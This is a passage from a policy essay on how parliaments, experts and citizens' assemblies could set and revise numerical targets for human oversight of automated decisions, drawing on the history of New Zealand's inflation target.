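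Inflation also needs only one target, while human control may need hundreds, for decisions ranging from parking fines to cancer scans. A parliament can't debate them all, but it could decide the trade-off behind them. Suppose it rules that correcting a wrong refusal of housing benefit justifies up to 30 hours of staff time. In the earlier example, 500 extra hours a month raised the detection rate from 60% to 70%, at 25 hours for each extra correction. Suppose the next 500 hours would raise the rate only to 75%, adding 10 corrections at 50 hours each. The experts would then set this office's target at 70%. If parliament had allowed 60 hours, the target would be 75%.

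An office whose software makes fewer mistakes would get a different target without another vote in Parliament. Someone other than the office would have to measure the costs, because the office could exaggerate them to get an easier target. Parliament would still have to name the decisions, such as evictions, that a person must judge whatever the cost.

Experts can still advise on the level of the target. Pickering and Persson (2020), in *Democratising planetary boundaries*, propose that scientists formulate the boundaries and that experts, citizens and policy-makers negotiate "planetary targets" through repeated exchanges. Citizens must be able to contest the value judgements involved, but experts must remain free to warn of risks they consider unacceptable. In the same way, researchers who had studied a hundred housing offices could warn that any target below 50% would leave most victims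 of error without help. Parliament could still set the target at 45%, but it would have to explain why.

### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly might make the value judgement under less pressure from companies or party leaders. The organisers usually invite a large random sample of the population, then choose members from those who accept so that the assembly matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear witnesses, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations. Most people decline the invitation, so the members may be unusually interested even if the assembly matches the population on all these characteristics.

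France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate is among the best-known citizens' assemblies. From October 2019, its 150 members worked on how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron rejected a few, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and parliament weakened others in the climate law of 2021. For example, the members had wanted to end domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. The members gave the government's treatment of their proposals an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

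The convention divided the work in the opposite way from Debelle and Fischer. The government had already set the 40% goal, and the citizens chose the means, which takes much more technical knowledge. For human control, it would make more sense to ask citizens about the goal. A hundred people can form a sensible view in a few weekends on whether software may evict a family, or on how much staff time a wrong refusal deserves. They are less qualified to design a test for automation bias.

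The assemblies on AI so far have been given broad questions and little power. The People's Panel on AI, which met around the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, had only 11 members. They asked for a global body to govern AI and for citizens to have a central place in British decisions about it. In 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU, 60 citizens chosen by lot discussed AI and delivered general messages. An inspector could not use either panel's conclusions to decide whether an office has enough human control.

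The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such assemblies the power to decide. Suppose 70 of 100 members arrive opposed to letting software settle small benefit claims, and only 40 still are after hearing the evidence. The wider public has not heard the evidence, so about 70% of it remains opposed. A government that follows the assembly asks the majority to obey a decision it disagrees with, made by people it did not choose and can't remove. The reason to trust the members was that they resembled the public, but deliberation has changed their views and weakened that resemblance.

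One reply is that citizens already defer to judges and officials whose evidence they have not studied. But judges and officials act under laws that an elected parliament can change, so the reply justifies giving an assembly an advisory role but not the final say. It is better to let the public judge the assembly's recommendation. In 2004 an assembly in the Canadian province of British Columbia recommended a new voting system, and the government put it to a referendum. Almost 58% voted in favour, just short of the 60% required, so the old system stayed. Lafont herself sees a use for assemblies that start a public debate instead of ending it.

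Pearse (2020), in *Deliberation, Citizen Science and Covid‐19*, wants citizens and experts to deliberate together, so that people with authority over policy hear the citizens. Citizens could also question the engineers who know what a target would cost. But the engineers could dominate the discussion, so the citizens might need to vote without them.

### What surveys can and cannot supply

Surveying the public would be cheaper. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 55% of American adults and 57% of AI experts said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives. These answers don't show how much control people want. Someone who wants more may want slightly more or a veto over everything, and could give the same answer in ten years after gaining a great deal. The survey of American workers described earlier came closer to measuring the desired level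 of control, because it asked about particular tasks on a fixed scale.

A better question for setting a target would include the trade-off. For example, people could choose between a housing office where officials catch 60% of wrong refusals and one where they catch 70% but every decision takes a week longer. Their answers would still be first reactions, so a parliament might compare them with the conclusions of an assembly that had heard the evidence. A large difference would show which facts changed people's minds, and the parliament should publish those facts before any vote.

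### Advice from the systems being regulated

Committee members, legislators and assembly organisers who set targets for control over machines may all use AI to summarise evidence and draft text, and the AI may come from a company that the target will bind. Targets for inflation and wetlands do not have this difficulty. Even if nobody intends to manipulate the target, a summary could influence it just by mentioning a typical detection rate. The students who played water commissioners moved their allocations by about a quarter of the difference between the past figures they read. If a figure in a summary had the same effect, giving the typical rate as 90% instead of 60% would raise the chosen target by about seven points.

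An assembly could test for this. Half of the members would read a briefing written by people, and the other half would read one written by an AI. The organisers would then compare the targets the two groups chose before meeting. A committee could write its own proposal before consulting any AI, then publish it alongside the version it wrote afterwards. These precautions work only while enough people can still write a competent briefing without AI help, which is a reason to set up the procedure soon.

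People not yet born can't help set these targets, although they will live with the result. They will be able to repeal a target that demands too much human control, but if it demands too little, they may inherit offices that no longer have the expertise to take control back. The people setting targets today can't know what level of control people will want in 2060, but they could require each office to keep enough trained officials to work without the software for a month, and to prove it in a yearly drill.

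## How do targets become fixed, and how do they go out of date?

A target set in 2026 could still be in force in 2060, even if nobody remembers the reason for it. The 2% inflation target, which grew out of a politician's remark on television, has lasted, and most rich countries now aim for 2% or close to it.

### A number from a television interview

In the 1970s and early 1980s, prices in New Zealand usually rose by 10% to 15% a year. By March 1988 inflation was down to 9%. Brash recalls in *Inflation targeting 14 years on* that the finance minister, Roger Douglas, worried that the public would expect the government to relax and settle for 5% to 7%. On 1 April Douglas told a television interviewer that he wanted prices to be truly stable, with inflation "around 0, or 0 to one per cent". According to Sherwin's *Inflation targeting*, the remark surprised the country's central bank, the Reserve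 Bank of New Zealand, as much as everyone else.

Officials then had to turn the remark into a target. They assumed that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about one percentage point, so prices would be stable when the index rose by 1% a year. In *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation* (2008), Brash, who became the Bank's governor in September 1988, explains the target of 0% to 2% as that 1%, plus or minus a point because monetary policy is imprecise. Works in Progress' *How one Kiwi tamed inflation* (2025) reports instead that the Bank added a point for measurement bias to the top of Douglas's range. Both accounts give the same range, which nobody seems to have formally approved. Michael Reddell, who headed the Bank's monetary policy unit, said the number was settled "more by osmosis than by ministerial sign-off". In Reuters' *The mouse that roared* (2023), Douglas remembered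 simply announcing 2%.

The Reserve Bank Act of 1989 made price stability the sole aim of monetary policy but didn't set a numerical target. It required the finance minister and the governor to define price stability in a written, public agreement. The first agreement, in 1990, set the target at 0% to 2% inflation. The deadline was the end of 1992 because David Caygill, who had replaced Douglas as finance minister, liked the sound of "0 to 2 by '92". Inflation fell below 2% a year early. Unemployment rose from 6.4% to 11% over the same three years, though a stock market crash and other reforms probably contributed.

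Douglas deliberately set his target below the inflation of the recent past. A target based on New Zealand's average since 1970 would have been above 10%, and one based on what people had come to expect would have been 5% to 7%. Experience still helped show what was possible, since the United States had already brought its own inflation down sharply. The target came from an idea of what stable prices are, with allowances for errors in measuring and controlling inflation, and nobody had calculated which rate would do the most good.

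### How the number moved and spread

New Zealand has since changed its target several times. The table follows McDermott and Williams (2018), *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*.

| Year | Target | Middle of the range | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0–2% | 1% | Stable prices, allowing for errors |
| 1996 | 0–3% | 1.5% | A new coalition government preferred a wider range |
| 2002 | 1–3% | 2% | Politicians and businesses feared that a low target held back growth |
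| 2012 | 1–3%, with a focus on 2% | 2% | The public had long expected inflation near the top of the range |

The middle of the target range doubled in 12 years, from 1% to 2%. At 1% a year, prices rise by about 10% in a decade, and at 2% by about 22%. The reason for the 2002 change was weak, because the Reserve Bank had found no clear evidence that inflation of 2% would be better or worse for long-run growth than 1.5%. Reddell's blog post *Raising the inflation target….in 2002* (Croaking Cassandra, 2016) describes a longstanding unease at the time about why the country's economy was not catching up with others.

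Other countries had copied the method long before that. Canada adopted a target in February 1991, Britain in October 1992, Sweden and Finland in early 1993, Australia later, in about 1993, and Spain in November 1994. Britain, Sweden and Finland had just lost their fixed exchange rates and needed something else to guide policy. The US Federal Reserve announced its 2% goal in 2012, and the Bank of Japan followed in 2013.

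Many central bankers were sceptical of inflation targets at first. When Canada's governor described his target to colleagues in Basel in 1991, they thought he would probably miss it and damage his bank's reputation. But Canadian inflation averaged 1.9% from then until 2018, and results like this persuaded others.

The good results are evidence that a public target can work. They are weaker evidence for a target of 2%, because few of these countries tried a very different rate. Agreement among 20 central banks would be stronger evidence for 2% if each had calculated the best rate of inflation independently than if they had looked at what their neighbours were doing.

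### Why 2% stays

The best-known proposal for a higher inflation target came from Blanchard, Dell'Ariccia and Mauro, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In *Rethinking Macroeconomic Policy* (2010), they asked whether central banks should aim for 4% inflation in normal times. A central bank fights a recession by cutting interest rates, but it can't cut them far below zero because people would hold cash instead. Interest rates tend to be higher when inflation is higher, so a higher target leaves more room for cuts.

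Suppose interest rates are normally one percentage point above inflation. With a 2% inflation target, the normal rate is 3%, so the central bank can cut by three points before it reaches zero. With a 4% target, it can cut by five. The difference can matter, since the Reserve Bank of New Zealand cut its rate by 5.75 points in the year from June 2008.

Critics of the proposal replied that people would bear the costs of higher inflation every year, while the extra room would help only in a severe recession. They also feared that a bank that moved its target once would struggle to convince people that it wouldn't move it again. Evidence from New Zealand supports both sides. Long-run expectations rose as soon as the target did in 2002, which suggests that a central bank can move expectations to a new level, but also that they are not firmly fixed at the old one.

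Unlike the 4% proposal, recent changes have lowered inflation targets. South Africa cut its target from 4.5% to 3% in 2025, according to Világgazdaság's *Az inflációs cél csökkentésének lehetséges gazdasági hatásai* (2026), a Hungarian article on the effects of such cuts. In October 2026 Hungary's central bank decided to lower its target from 3% to 2.5%, starting in 2028. In November Macklem's *Keeping inflation low and stable in an uncertain world* (2026) explained why the Bank of Canada, which he heads, is keeping its 2% target for another five years. The Bank had consulted the public and found strong support for the target, according to The Canadian Press's *Public support is strong for two per cent inflation target* (2026).

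Some critics object to inflation targeting itself, whatever the target. Otmar Issing, a former chief economist of the European Central Bank, argues in *Es hora de replantearse los objetivos de inflación* (September 2026) that faith in inflation targeting stopped central banks from examining why they failed to foresee the inflation that began in 2021. He thinks they should have noticed how fast the money supply was growing. Issing makes an exception for Kevin Warsh, the new chair of the Federal Reserve, who has set up five task forces to reassess its policies, including one on the inflation framework.

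Canadians' support for 2% could be a status quo bias, since they have lived with a target of about that size for three decades. But the cost of changing the target is also a good reason to keep it, and one that Bostrom and Ord accept. Employers, unions and lenders have signed contracts that assume inflation of about 2%, and an unexpected rise to 4% would transfer money from lenders to borrowers. This reason did not exist in 1991. It developed because the Bank kept the target, and the same would have happened with a target of 3%. It can therefore justify keeping 2% without showing that 2% was the best choice.

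### Would people's belief in the target help?

An inflation target works partly because people believe in it. Workers who expect prices to rise by 6% ask for at least 6% more pay, and their employers raise prices to cover it. If they expect 2%, they can accept a smaller raise without becoming poorer, which makes it easier to keep inflation low. Brash recalls that in late 1990 the head of New Zealand's trade unions publicly criticised the inflation target as too narrow, but urged unions to moderate their wage demands because high ones would now lead to job losses.

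The size of this effect is uncertain. Brash also cites a study by Guy Debelle that suggests New Zealand lost about as much output in lowering inflation as Australia did, though Australia had no target at the time. He doesn't put much weight on the comparison, because New Zealand's inflation had been worse and a new sales tax had pushed prices up. But he acknowledges that he can't prove his view that the target helped.

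A target for human control isn't met just because people believe it is. If everyone in the invented housing offices believes that officials catch 70% of the software's mistakes, that belief doesn't make the officials catch more of them. They may even catch fewer. A programmer who trusts the officials to find errors may test the software less, and an applicant who trusts them may not read her refusal carefully enough to appeal.

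A published target can still help people coordinate. Suppose a government announces in 2027 that, from 2030, officials must catch 70% of planted errors. Software companies then know to design screens that make mistakes easy to see, colleges know what to teach, and city councils know to budget for reviewers. This works even if people doubt that the target will be met, as long as they expect the government to check.

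The target could also restrain other decisions. In the mid-1990s New Zealand's government made planned tax cuts conditional on several things, including that the Reserve Bank did not expect to tighten policy much in response. Similarly, before cutting a housing office's staff, a council could have to show that the remaining officials would meet the detection target.

This difference affects how often a target should change. Each change to an inflation target risks weakening the belief that makes it work. Changing a target for human control wastes some training and software, but it doesn't make officials worse at finding mistakes. A government can therefore start with a rough number, as New Zealand did for inflation, and revise it more freely. It also has more reason to revise it, because the technology changes much faster than the meaning of stable prices.

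### The measure drifts

A target's number can stay the same while the measure it applies to changes. From December 1990, New Zealand's agreements listed shocks outside the Reserve Bank's control, such as a jump in oil prices, and required the Bank to calculate how much each had added to inflation. If measured inflation was 2.6% and the Bank attributed 0.8 points to oil, "underlying" inflation was 1.8% and within the target. McDermott and Williams report that the Bank found it increasingly hard to decide what to exclude, and was open to the criticism that it could adjust the calculation to meet its target. By 1997 it had moved away from the underlying measure.

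Better measurement can also make a target out of date. The original target was based on the assumption that the index overstated inflation by one percentage point, so measured inflation of 2% meant that prices were really rising by 1%. If statisticians cut that error to 0.2 points, measured inflation of 2% would mean a real rise of 1.8%, and the same target would allow almost twice as much actual inflation.

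In a measure of human control, the easiest thing to change is what counts as a decision. Suppose an office makes 10,000 housing benefit decisions a month, and officials can really change 4,000 of them, or 40%. A software update then also counts 10,000 routine address confirmations as decisions, all of which officials can easily correct. The share they can change rises to 14,000 out of 20,000, or 70%, but applicants whose claims the software has refused are no better off.

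### The technology changes

Rules that require a person to check a machine's work are usually based on the assumption that the person makes the result more accurate. That assumption was safe when machines made many obvious mistakes, but it may become false as machines improve, even if the rules and the people who follow them stay the same.

In the hypothetical office below, officials review 3,100 decisions a month. As the software improves, they continue to catch 60% of the wrong decisions and wrongly override 2% of the right ones.

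| Wrong decisions before review | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 150 | 57 | 157 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 50 | 30 | 61 | 81 |

The review is very useful at first, makes no difference when 1 decision in 31 is wrong, and does harm when errors are rarer than that. If the office knows its officials' two rates, it can calculate this threshold in advance and write it into the rule. For example, the rule could require the office to train its officials better, limit review to riskier cases or end the review once a random audit finds fewer than 1 wrong decision in 31.

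Empirical evidence on this question also goes out of date. The survey by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems they tested are now several generations old. The average loss it found from combining people and AI is best read as a result about those older systems. Its more lasting finding is that adding people helped only where they were better at the task than the AI. Such tasks should become rarer as AI improves, but the survey can't show which ones remain.

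Newer evidence from medicine suggests that an office should ask which checks still help, rather than whether people should check. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomised trial called MASAI, with about 106,000 women, compared this with a system in which AI estimated each scan's risk, one radiologist read most scans and two read the highest-risk scans. Results published in 2025 show that the new system found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

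The rule that two people must read every scan had therefore gone out of date in that setting. The trial doesn't show that the remaining radiologist is unnecessary, since a person read every scan in both groups. Finding more cancers also may not save more lives, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. But the trial tested people and software working together, and a regulator could repeat such a trial whenever the software changes substantially.

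### The reason lapses

Hungary's decision shows how an institution can notice that the reason for its target has weakened. Poorer countries often choose a somewhat higher inflation target because their prices tend to rise towards those of richer countries as their economies catch up. According to Portfolio's *Az MNB új célja* (2026), Hungarian prices are now above 70% of the euro-area average, and consumer goods prices are above 80%. Hungary has less catching up to do, so it needs less extra inflation. Its new target of 2.5% is still half a point above the European Central Bank's 2%.

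The reason was precise enough for anyone to check whether it still applied. The rule "Officials must review every refusal" has no such reason. It might be meant to correct errors, to give every family a human judgement, or to keep enough skilled officials to run the office without the software. Better software weakens the case for the rule only if the rule is meant to correct errors. A rule with all three purposes may still be worth keeping after one of them no longer applies, but probably with a different target.

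A target can also become too weak. Suppose a government accepted a detection rate of 60% when the software only calculated payments, and wrong payments were easy to correct. If the software now also decides evictions, the errors that go undetected can leave families without a home. Reviewers who looked only for outdated burdens on the office would miss this.

### Rules for revising a target

A review date is the simplest protection against an outdated target. Canada's government and central bank renew their agreement every five years, and New Zealand's law requires a review just as often. But governments can still make changes between reviews. Since 2019, New Zealand's governments have added and then removed an employment goal, and have done the same with housing. The Business Times' *RBNZ’s frequent remit adjustments risk policy error, OECD warns* (2026) reports the OECD's advice to keep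 the Reserve Bank's instructions stable for the full five years, and the IMF has given similar advice. The inflation target range stayed at 1% to 3% throughout, and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2023) confirmed it when the government dropped the employment goal.

For AI, five years may be too long. Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses, but to evaluate the Act as a whole every four years. The four-year review covers how much oversight counts as "effective", although software can change several times in that period. Events such as a major update, a new kind of decision or an audit result that crosses the 1-in-31 threshold could trigger an earlier review of a target for human control.

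A target range gives some flexibility between reviews. New Zealand's first inflation range was so narrow that the Reserve Bank concluded it could keep inflation inside it only by making the rest of the economy less stable. But with a wider range, New Zealanders came to expect inflation near the top, and the 2012 agreement had to name 2% as the point to aim for. An office allowed to catch between 60% and 80% of planted errors would probably settle near 60%, since that takes the least staff time. The government would do better to set a single minimum and use a range only to allow for chance in the test results.

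Emergencies need a separate rule, so that a temporary difficulty doesn't permanently lower the target. New Zealand first planned to renegotiate its target after every large shock, but soon found this impractical and instead listed acceptable reasons for missing it. If a factory closes and applications to a housing office double, the office might miss its target detection rate for three months. With such a list, it would report and explain the miss but keep the same target.

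Having to give reasons in public makes it harder to loosen a target quietly. New Zealand's finance minister can override the agreed target, but only in public, and no minister has done so. Brash thinks that publicity prevents both governments and central banks from changing course without "good and explainable reasons". The 2002 change shows the limits of this, because the government gave its reason openly but the evidence for it was thin. Still, the public record lets others criticise the decision, which they couldn't have done if the Bank had just tolerated higher inflation.

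Reporting results against the old target as well as the new one reveals small changes that add up. Brash reported in 2002 that New Zealand's inflation had averaged about 2% over the previous ten years, which is the top of the 1990 target range and the middle of today's. A housing office whose detection target fell from 70% to 65% and then to 60% could report success every year, unless it also had to publish its results against the original 70%. Keeping the old measure beside the new one helps in the same way, as the changing counts of crossed planetary boundaries showed. The office that began to count address confirmations would still report 40% on its old measure beside 70% on the new one.

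Whoever has the authority to revise the target also has to decide what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the target expires unless somebody renews it, it can't stay in force long after it is outdated, but a company that wants less human control only has to delay the decision. If the target stays until somebody replaces it, delay doesn't remove it, but it can become outdated. Keeping an outdated check for another year mostly wastes time and adds some mistakes, and an office can drop the check once it notices the problem. Losing the officials who know how to do the work is harder to reverse, so where that is the danger, the old target should stay until there is a new one.
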